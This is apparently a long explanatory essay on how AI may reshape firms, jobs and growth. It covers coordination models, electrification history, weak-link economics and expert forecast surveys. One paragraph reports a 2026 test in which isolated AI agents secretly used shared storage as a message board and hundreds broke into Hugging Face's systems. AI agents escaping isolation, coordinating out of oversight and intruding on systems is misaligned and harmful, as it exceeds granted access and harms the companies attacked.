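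People can lose their jobs gradually or suddenly. Imas and colleagues show this by raising people's minimum acceptable pay to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy. In the gradual case, people and AI work in the same firm. The AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its score on both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. The firm gradually replaces its specialists and has none left once the score reaches about 3.3.

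In the sudden case, AI and people work in separate firms. AI scores 4 on both tasks, and its coordination score rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until the score reaches about 0.85, when they all lose them. At 0.80, an AI firm of the best size produces 12.2 units per copy, compared with 13.8 per person in a human team. At 0.85 the two are almost equal. Since a copy and a person cost the same, any further improvement makes every human firm too expensive at once, so a 13% rise in AI's productivity eliminates all the specialists' jobs. At that point the coordination score is still well below 1 and the best AI firm has only about 11 copies, so sudden job losses wouldn't require giant firms.

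Growth in firm size can also lead to further growth. Larger firms gain more from good coordination, so if AI coordinates better than people, a growing firm replaces people with AI. This raises the firm's average coordination and makes further growth worthwhile. If people coordinate better, replacing them with AI lowers average coordination and slows growth.

These results all depend on assumptions, and Imas and colleagues say repeatedly that their scenarios are not forecasts. They concede that their formula for output is a little "ad hoc", and the numbers don't describe real firms. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. For that to be the best size, coordination would have to be about 0.9999992, but the example gives most people 0.75. When coordination is close to 1, a tiny change in it greatly changes the best size, and nobody has found a way to measure it precisely for people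 or AI. The general result is more robust. In a large enough market, an industry has many firms if AI firms eventually become less productive as they grow, and close to one firm if they never do.

Imas and colleagues think that present AI is a long way below the threshold, and they cite several kinds of evidence:

- On standard workflows, teams of AI agents failed at between 41% and 87% of tasks because they misunderstood one another, lost information or checked their work badly.
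- On planning tasks where each step depends on the last, adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70%.
- Adding agents brought roughly half the improvement that came from letting one agent reason for longer.
- Noam Brown of OpenAI said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. In training, agents often settle into working alone.

The first two results date from 2025, so they describe older models. Brown's more recent estimate suggests that the 10,000 agents that solved the fluid-flow problem may not have worked much like an organisation, since that many agents can achieve a great deal by trying separate ideas.

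During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test was scored, and around 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of coordination because the agents weren't doing their assigned work. But 700 agents acting together without anyone having planned it is also a sign that agents can coordinate. The model uses a single number for coordination, which doesn't separate how well agents work together from whether they do so for their employer. Experiments on misconduct in AI teams suggest that this difference matters.

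### A job is more than its tasks

The main objection to the idea of digital workers is that a job is more than a list of tasks. Much of an office manager's job, for example, is working out what the tasks are. The manager notices that a supplier has stopped replying, guesses why, and decides that someone should look for another before anybody asks. The manager also takes the blame if the office runs out of paper, which is one reason colleagues trust the manager's judgment.

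Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes a simple method in which a researcher picks tasks from their own job, gives them to AI agents and repeats the exercise as the agents improve. This is much more realistic than an exam. But choosing the tasks is part of the job, so an agent could pass every test and still be unable to replace the researcher.

The time AI saves also doesn't translate directly into fewer workers or more output. The 2.2% of hours that AI saves in the US come to about two hours a week for each person who uses it. Together those hours are equal to as many as 3.5 million full-time jobs, but they are spread across more than 60 million people, and few employers can cut a job when each worker saves only two hours a week. To benefit from the savings, a firm has to reorganize who does what, which takes time and may create jobs that didn't exist before.

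Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker avoids the objection by definition, since it can do the whole job, including the parts nobody has written down. If such a system arrives, firms could start by replacing people one at a time, but it's less clear that they would keep doing so. Farmers didn't replace each farmhand with a mechanical one, and a firm designed around AI would have little reason to keep jobs based on how much one person can learn and do in a day. It could also create jobs that no human employee has ever had, so the AI doing them wouldn't replace anyone. In the firm Patel imagines, for example, a copy of the chief executive might run for ten minutes to check a single change to a program, report what it found and stop.

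## AI as an ordinary technology

A firm designed around AI might have little use for jobs as people know them. But most work happens in existing firms, which have often taken decades to reorganise around a new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the same would be true of AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to bring profound changes, but over decades.

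They also assume that AI will keep getting more capable. Their argument is about what has to happen between AI becoming able to do something and the economy changing as a result. Whether a new model is disappointing or impressive is therefore not evidence for or against their view.

### From methods to adaptation

The original essay separates AI methods, applications and adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan later divided adoption into two stages, because people can change their habits much faster than institutions can change their rules. Most of the examples below come from a World Bank talk by Narayanan.

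| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods: researchers give AI a new ability | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Applications: developers turn the ability into a product | An AI code editor | Unreliable output, and knowledge that organisations have never written down |
| Early adoption: people start using the product | Someone making a simple app with AI | The time it takes to change habits and learn the risks |
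| Adaptation: organisations and laws change to suit it | Software personalised for each user | Regulation, and changes that many people have to make together |

Driving shows the gap between methods and applications. The game-playing program AlphaZero played chess against itself and within hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, since better driving lets a company collect better data. But that loop took over two decades, because a car's mistakes can kill people and companies could expand each round of testing only by a limited amount.

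Hospitals are an example of slow adoption. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the condition. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed about 50 kinds of software that make predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods.

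Offering people a product is also much quicker than getting them to use it. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that almost a year after ChatGPT's first "thinking" model came out, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 started choosing the model automatically. This example partly undermines their case, since a small change to the product removed a barrier that had looked like human habit.

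Even widespread use of AI may not produce much of value. Kapoor and Narayanan think that in law and scientific research, competition can turn AI's help into an arms race. If a landlord's lawyer and a tenant's lawyer both use AI to write longer filings, each produces more work, but the court is no closer to a decision.

### People as supervisors

As AI takes over more tasks, Kapoor and Narayanan expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI what to do, monitoring it and stepping in when something goes wrong. Factory work has already changed this way. People who would once have made things by hand now program robots, check quality and deal with breakdowns.

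"AI as Normal Technology" favours audits before a system goes into use, monitoring that alerts a person to unusual behaviour, strict limits on what each system can access, and automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading when prices swing too far. It doesn't recommend that a person approve every action, because that would waste much of the benefit, and either the approvers would stop paying attention or a less careful competitor would win.

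Telling AI what to do can be a large job. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google hadn't revealed how many attempts it took to produce. They still thought the project added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods almost on their own.

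Kapoor and Narayanan expect market forces to keep people in charge, because badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. This is plausible when a firm is harmed by its own mistakes and discovers them quickly, but less so when the harm falls on someone else or takes years to appear. The argument also depends on human supervisors improving the result. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that supervisors no longer do so in chess, but they think few real jobs depend so heavily on fast calculation.

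### How factories adopted electricity

Their main historical example comes from the economic historian Paul David. *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) compared computers, which had done surprisingly little for productivity, with the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had power stations within a few years. But in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. The motors' share reached about half around 1920. The large gains in manufacturing productivity came in the early 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations.

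The delay had a lot to do with how factories worked. A steam-powered factory usually had one big engine, which turned long overhead shafts connected to the machines by belts. Owners stacked several floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed, according to History News Network. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, even if that meant carrying half-finished goods back and forth.

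Many factory owners who electrified early replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Others used one motor for each group of machines. Either change saved some energy but left the factory much as it was. The bigger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also stop one machine for repairs without stopping the rest. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) concluded that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same workers and equipment.

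David gave several reasons why this took so long. Electricity was expensive at first, and engineers and architects had to learn how to design the new factories. Many steam-powered factories still worked well enough that replacing them would have lost money. Suppose factories last 40 years and their owners electrify only when replacing them. Even if the electric design is clearly better from the first day, half of all factories will still use steam after 20 years.

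Later research supports much of this account. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) found that, in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, factories that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that didn't. It attributes part of the delay to the need for better power transmission and financial markets. Average wages rose, but skilled workers gained more than others and workers' share of income fell. However, David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, reject a purely technological explanation of the 1920s boom and stress how American electrification differed from Britain's in the same period.

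Only some of these causes of delay apply to AI. A law firm can start using a chatbot without a new power line, a new building or a bank loan. But someone still has to work out how a law firm should operate when drafting costs almost nothing, and trying may be the only way to find out. Forty years is therefore a poor forecast for AI, although its largest gains may also come only after firms reorganise.

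### Weak links

Reorganising matters because the steps in most work depend on one another, so speeding up one of them may achieve little. Economists call a step that holds back the others a weak link. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet US growth has stayed at around 2% a year.

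Suppose that developing a product takes ten steps, one after another, and each takes a person a month. Suppose also that AI is 100 times faster than a person at any step it takes over.

| Steps done by AI | Months per product | Speed, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 9.01 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5.05 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 1.09 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 100 |

Automating the last step adds far more speed than automating the first nine combined. If AI took over one step every four years, the process would speed up by about 3.5% a year for the first twenty years and by about 46% a year for the last eight. Someone who saw only the first twenty years could reasonably conclude that AI was an ordinary technology. The example is extreme because it assumes every step is essential. In practice, firms can sometimes avoid a slow step, as carmakers did when they began simulating some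 crash tests.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this idea to the whole economy. They estimate that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity. At that rate, a machine that just matches a worker when it takes over a task will be about 2.4 times as productive as the worker thirty years later. Much of the benefit of automation therefore comes long after the machine takes over. These numbers are preliminary, and the February abstract on Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) put a similar gap at 5 points or more. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, about half of past economic growth came from automation.

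*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports a projection from Jones and Tonetti's model in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and any growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. The Anthropic Institute's middle scenario has a gain about twice as large by 2030. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, machines improve at every task as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor criticises even this as too slow and predicts growth of at least 30% by then, mainly in the expectation that automation will happen sooner.

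Weak links delay explosive growth but don't rule it out. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of them. People who accept the same model can still disagree by many decades about when that will happen, depending on how long they think the last few essential tasks will take to automate. The thirty-year record of fast computers and steady growth does little to settle the disagreement, because computers didn't automate most of those tasks.

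### The case for faster change

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI to advance and spread much faster than Kapoor and Narayanan do. Its reply to them, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, so cautious institutions like hospitals are a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. Many doctors started typing treatment plans into ChatGPT and asking whether they had missed anything, without waiting for a hospital to buy a better sepsis tool.

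The two sides disagree about how many doctors use chatbots in their clinical work. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The surveys probably asked different doctors about different kinds of use, but a sixfold gap makes it hard to settle how fast AI is spreading now, let alone later.

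The AI Futures Project also questions the lesson from self-driving cars. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive doesn't have to take twenty years. Current AI learns inefficiently from its data, but future AI may not. This is a good reply to the claim that learning has to be slow, but a weaker one to the other limits, because a car that learned to drive in an afternoon would still need regulators to approve it and customers to buy it.

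A more important difference from electricity is that AI can help with its own adoption. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI agent can connect itself to a firm's software, rewrite the manuals and answer employees' questions about the new system. It could also propose a new way of organising the firm, though managers might reject a plan that eliminated their jobs.

New firms could avoid that problem by using AI from the start, much as owners building new factories could install individual motors without scrapping anything. But they would have to grow before they mattered to the economy. If AI-run firms began with 0.1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have half of it in nine years. If their share grew by 20% a year, reaching half would take 34 years. AI workers can be copied quickly, but winning customers, getting licences and building warehouses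 may take longer.

In a 2023 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu argued that AI could cause explosive growth because an economy could invest in more AI workers just as it invests in more machines. The extra workers would produce more goods and ideas, which would pay for still more workers. The economist Matt Clancy was more doubtful, partly because regulation, slow experiments and tasks that AI couldn't do might limit growth.

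AI research might also speed up well before the rest of the economy, because AI companies are lightly regulated, know how to use AI and have strong incentives to do so. The AI Futures Project expects this to create a loop in which AI improves itself and eventually becomes capable enough to overcome many of the other barriers. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their guide that better technical design can't remove barriers that lie outside the technology.

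Whether the loop can run inside a few companies depends on how much AI needs to learn from real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* interprets Kapoor and Narayanan as claiming that each round of progress must wait until the previous one has been widely deployed. It also describes the opposite possibility, in which an AI gains general skills by becoming extremely good at programming and needs little feedback from other fields.

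### Later revisions and the evidence from 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan have become more open to the possibility of self-improving AI. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it, although they admitted in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. In July 2026, Narayanan wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improving AI. He still argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

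In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation that will study bottlenecks and the prospects for self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to matter more than progress in AI's abilities. But the July condition, that their framework holds only until AI can improve itself, makes this prediction much narrower. If self-improving AI is only a few years away, the framework is of little use for predicting the decades that follow.

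Slow economic growth in 2026 is consistent with both views, since the AI Futures Project expects the most important early changes to happen inside AI companies. A better test is how long most firms take to depend on AI for a task once it can do that task reliably and cheaply. A lag of only a year or two in ordinary industries would be strong evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's view. If firms had still changed little five years after AI could reliably do most office work, critics of that view would have to explain why.

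So far, AI's ability has grown much faster than the time it saves. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that AI's success rate on the Remote Labor Index, the test built from freelance projects, reached 16.1% in July 2026, more than six times the rate when the test launched the previous October. In the year to mid-2026, the share of work hours that AI saves Americans rose by only about a fifth. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view, but AI also still failed at about five projects in six, so clients had little reason to reorganise around it.

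AI has spread faster where it has been useful for longer. Electric motors took about two decades to go from less than 5% of factory power to half. Less than four years after ChatGPT came out, most American workers who read documents for technical information regularly used AI to help. Many of them may not have reorganized their work around AI, like factory owners who bought an electric motor but kept the belts that had carried power from the steam engine.

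## Why the picture stays vague

The factory owners who kept their belts could see working electric motors, but most of them probably couldn't have described the single-storey factories that would later make the motors profitable. Garfinkel concluded from a similar case in farming that people should assume it is very hard to form a concrete image of an economy with much more capable AI, and should distrust any image that comes easily.

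The argument that an economically important AI system is hard to picture has four premises. Automation changes which tasks exist. New technologies do things that nobody had thought to list. What people use them for depends on laws, firms and habits that don't exist yet. Finally, people tend to think about distant events abstractly, so they may not notice how little detail their picture contains. The premises are independent, and some are much stronger than others.

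### Tractors and ploughmen

Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that new work appears as machines take over the old, so it would have been a mistake, before industrial machinery, to imagine its effects as the same economy with tractors in place of the people ploughing. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. If the rest of the economy had stayed the same, more than a third of the workforce would have had no work. Instead, people moved into jobs that a farming family in 1900 had no reason to imagine, such as air traffic control and software testing.

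It is easy to make the same mistake about AI, even when trying not to. *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be*, an essay about AI that can do most jobs, warns that the resulting world will be hard to recognise. It offers no specific picture, only "a floor on how weird it will be". But its examples are quite familiar. In them, a chief executive has dozens or hundreds of AI assistants, and when a competitor launches a product at 2:00 in the morning, customers' AI representatives call at 2:01 to hear the response. The examples keep chief executives, product launches and customer calls, so they largely describe today's economy with AI added.

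How much this matters depends on how far ahead one looks. Most of the work that people will do in 2028 is probably on somebody's list already, so crossing tasks off that list is a reasonable way to think about the next two years, but a much worse way to think about 2050. Unlike tractors, AI might also take over the new tasks as soon as they appear, so new work wouldn't necessarily be work for people.

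Many new technologies also do things that nobody was doing before. Garfinkel's examples were railways and tanks, which came out of industrialisation, and social media, which came out of computing. None of them is well described as a machine doing a person's old job. The essay on the AGI future uses an example from the journalist Derek Thompson. Someone who saw an early English steam engine in 1780 could have accurately called it a device for pumping water out of coal mines, but that description would have been far too narrow. Thompson prefers to describe the engine as a way to detach economic growth from population growth, which would have allowed a writer at the time to predict the future.

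That seems too generous to the writer, because many other sweeping claims about machines would have sounded just as good in 1780, and nobody could tell which one was right. Even someone who believed the right one would have had no reason to expect railways from it, let alone suburbs.

A complete list of an AI's abilities still wouldn't be enough to predict how people will use them. Suppose an AI can fight an eviction better than most lawyers. If courts let it speak for tenants, nearly every tenant might contest an eviction, and the landlords' AI might settle most cases within minutes. If only licensed lawyers may appear in court, the same AI drafts documents for them and the tenant still pays a large bill. Knowing more about the AI wouldn't help anyone predict which will happen, because that depends on a rule legislators haven't written.

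An exchange on an AI safety forum shows how much the economic impact of AI could vary at a given level of capability. A researcher had written about AI that is powerful enough to be extremely useful and dangerous without being wildly superhuman. A reader asked what fraction of world GDP would be attributable to AI by then, suggesting 1–10%, 50% or 90%. The researcher instead defined these systems as ones that could make a machine learning research team 30 times faster while less than doubling its costs. By the time they existed, AI might already have made GDP more than four times as large. Or it might have raised output by less than 10%, because there weren't enough chips to run many copies and few firms had started using them.

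Even this unusually precise definition of an AI's abilities leaves the size of the economy uncertain by a factor of almost four. Timing explains some of the uncertainty, since the researcher expected a massive effect once firms had adapted. But many arguments about risk concern the period before firms adapt, when the same AI could be either the basis of the economy or a minor part of it.

### Distance and abstraction

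The psychological premise comes from construal level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, happen to people unlike themselves, or seem unlikely. In an example from *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory*, someone going to a conference next year might think about learning of new research, while someone going tomorrow might think about ironing pants. If the theory is right, it could explain why people readily discuss "AI that automates science" without considering practical details such as who orders the chemicals.

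Liberman and Trope published one of the main experiments in 1998. In experiments of this kind, people imagine doing everyday things either soon or in the distant future, and researchers measure how abstractly they describe them. For locking a door, a concrete description might be "putting a key in the lock" and an abstract one "securing the house". Psychologists often report the result as

d = (average for the distant group − average for the near group) / standard deviation

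where the standard deviation measures how much people within a group differ from one another. The original result was d = 0.92, which is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person thinking about the distant future would be more abstract than a random person thinking about the near future about 74% of the time.

*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and Ask, 2026) reports a much larger test, called CLIMR. Laboratories around the world repeated the 1998 experiment and ran three others on the remaining kinds of distance, with a total of 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. The effect of distance in time was d = 0.08, so the 74% falls to about 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Distance in space and unlikelihood had no clear effect. Social distance seemed to make people think less abstractly, the opposite of the prediction,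 but this effect disappeared once Calderon and colleagues allowed for the answer options differing in how pleasant they sounded as well as in how abstract they were.

A gap this large between the original and the replication isn't very surprising. *Call for labs for construal level theory replication project* (Keil, 2020) noted signs of publication bias in the earlier research and a median sample of only 48 people. With 24 people in each group, a result reaches the usual standard of statistical significance only if d is about 0.58 or more, which is seven times the effect in the replication. If journals mostly print significant results, a literature of such small studies will report large effects whether or not they exist.

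Defenders of the theory have replied that the replication included many inattentive participants, which would make any real effect look smaller. In a smaller study, *Association between abstraction level and time*, Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023) timed people as they sorted words with two keys. People were faster when words about the future shared a key with abstract nouns and words about the present shared one with concrete nouns, but this pattern was largely absent for words about the past. The results suggest a real effect, though perhaps not the one the theory predicts. Last year is as far away as next year, so distance alone can't explain the difference between past and future. It may arise because people know more details about the past.

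A lack of information would explain vagueness about AI well enough without a special theory. Someone who thinks abstractly about next year's conference can ask the organisers for the room number, but nobody can look up how a company will be organised in 2045. The argument for distrusting present intuitions is better without construal level theory, which adds little to it.

### When experts answer the same question twice

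Surveys suggest that experts' picture isn't very stable, though it might be clearer than other people's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One question was when machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The instructions for both were to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

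The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of automating all tasks by 2047 and a 50% chance of automating all occupations by 2116. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, because occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or at least come close. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, and they don't know why.

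One possible reason is that respondents answered the question about occupations after estimating when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after naming an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make automation seem further away than thinking about "tasks" in general. This would fit the Anthropic Institute's survey, in which office workers expected AI to handle most of the tasks on a list but only about a quarter of their own working hours.

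The instructions for both questions excluded economic deployment, but a more recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), mistakenly explains the later date as one that requires deployment as well as ability. Even specialists reviewing the forecasts seem to easily confuse what AI can do with how the economy uses it.

The format of the question also affected the answers. Half the participants gave the year in which the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For the automation of all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first format and 34 with the second. Such a large difference suggests that people probably weren't basing their answers on a detailed picture.

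Newer results don't fit together much better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person.

| Survey | What AI must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
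| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than nine in ten professionals | 2050, if it happens this century |

The 2026 forecast gives a later date than the earlier forecast, even though its definition is easier to meet in most respects and AI had improved enormously in between. The 2026 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. For someone with exactly these views, the overall chance of AGI would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. The comparison isn't exact, because the panels were different and the 2026 question was really about when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed.

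On average, experts on the same panel gave a 35% chance that AI in 2040 would be about as important as electricity, 24% that it would be more like agriculture, and 11% that it would rank with the rise of humans. That leaves 30% for something less important than electricity.

Other forecasters expect much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Before this update, even the group's earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The expert panel's median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

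People who expected fast AI progress have recently made more accurate forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a spring survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to do software tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

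The contradictory answers about tasks and occupations suggest that many experts haven't settled what they are predicting. These answers are better evidence of a vague picture than disagreement over dates, since two engineers can agree on every detail of a bridge and disagree about when it will open.

### The same AI in different economies

A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago tried to keep AI's abilities apart from their economic effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Participants first forecast economic measures such as GDP growth for 2030 and 2050. They then made the same forecasts for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030, and estimated how likely each scenario was:

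- Slow: AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: it can handle almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Rapid: it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and can control robots that help in any home or factory.

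The scenarios describe only what AI can do, and an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. The instructions also reminded participants that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing organisations could delay its use.

Most people expected impressive AI and a fairly ordinary economy. The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61%, but the median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, only half a percentage point above the usual official and private medium-run forecasts. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of just 3.5%. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half the fall.

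Twenty years of 3.5% growth instead of 2% would make the economy about a third larger. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario reaches a gain of that size by 2030, with AI that does only 30% of the economy's work and no help from better robots. The scenario and the Chicago survey don't strictly contradict each other, because the Institute specifies how much people use AI and the survey leaves that open. But the survey's AI is more capable and has a much slower effect, so the estimates depend heavily on what people imagine happening after the AI arrives.

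Karger and colleagues also looked at why experts disagree about the long run. In a simplified version with two outcomes, a person's overall forecast is

growth = p × g₁ + (1 − p) × g₂

where p is the chance of rapid progress, g₁ is growth if it happens and g₂ is growth if it doesn't. Suppose two economists agree that growth will be 3.5% with rapid progress and 2% without it, but one thinks rapid progress is 20% likely and the other 60%. Their forecasts are 2.3% and 2.9%. Now suppose that both give rapid progress a 40% chance, but one expects it to bring growth of 2.5% and the other 8%. Their forecasts are 2.2% and 4.4%, much further apart.

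Karger and colleagues found that differences over the economic effects of very capable AI explain more of the disagreement among experts than differences over how fast AI will improve. Even if the rapid scenario came true, experts could still disagree about what would happen next. Disagreement was also greater among economists and among engineers than between the two groups.

However, the survey can't fully separate the two kinds of disagreement. Given a short description of AI that "surpasses people at most tasks", one person might picture excellent software on every worker's desk, and another might picture millions of agents that start companies and compete with the firms that built them. Some people on AI safety forums argue that economists tend toward the first picture because they are trained to treat every machine as capital, like a lathe. If they are right, some of the apparent disagreement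 about economics is disagreement about what the AI is.

### What working systems can show

These doubts were more persuasive in 2020, when hardly anyone had used a general-purpose AI system. Researchers can now test such systems on ordinary work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They studied whether AI's abilities jump suddenly in a few areas at a time, like crashing waves, or improve steadily across many, like a rising tide.

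The study found mostly a rising tide, meaning gradual improvement across many tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 the best models will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88% to 97% of the time. This is good evidence for Garfinkel's guess that the range of tasks AI can do would expand gradually.

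AI companies provide an even more concrete example. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Reporters can now visit such a workplace and ask the staff what they do, so nobody has to imagine it. But AI still has clear weaknesses. For example, GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

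So part of the picture is no longer vague, but that part mostly covers the present and near future. Mertens and colleagues took their tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of existing occupations. Their data show how quickly AI is becoming able to do those tasks but, as in the tractor example, can't show which new tasks will appear.

Interviews with AI researchers show a similar pattern. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers largely agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, turning from assistants into "autonomous AI developers". They disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading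 companies. Anthropic's figures from a year later suggest that at least one company had already made a good part of the progress the researchers agreed on.

### Aeroplane windows

Some features of an AI economy are easier to predict because they follow from costs and competition. Copying a trained model is cheap, so a useful one will probably run in many copies. A firm whose rivals answer customers in seconds can't easily wait an hour for a manager's approval. We can make these predictions if we know something about why buyers and developers choose one system over another, even if we can't picture any particular company.

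Garfinkel gave similar advice in response to the argument that developers will probably build an AI system that gathers power and resists interference, because most possible goals would lead a very capable system to do so. Garfinkel pointed out that the same reasoning fails badly for other technologies. If an aeroplane has 100 windows that could each be open or closed, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and only one has every window closed. Counting designs would lead us to expect airliners to fly with some windows open, but they don't, because engineers and airlines don't choose designs at random.

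The point can be made more exact. Suppose a fraction f of possible designs are safe, and the process of designing, testing and selling is k times as likely to pick any given safe design as any given unsafe one. The chance of ending up with a safe design is

kf / (kf + 1 − f)

If one design in a thousand is safe and the process is k times as likely to pick a given safe design as a given unsafe one, a process that ignores safety has a k of 1 and a 0.1% chance of picking a safe design. The chance rises to about 50% if k is 1,000 and 99.9% if k is a million. A process that favors safety strongly enough can therefore make a safe result likely even when few designs are safe.

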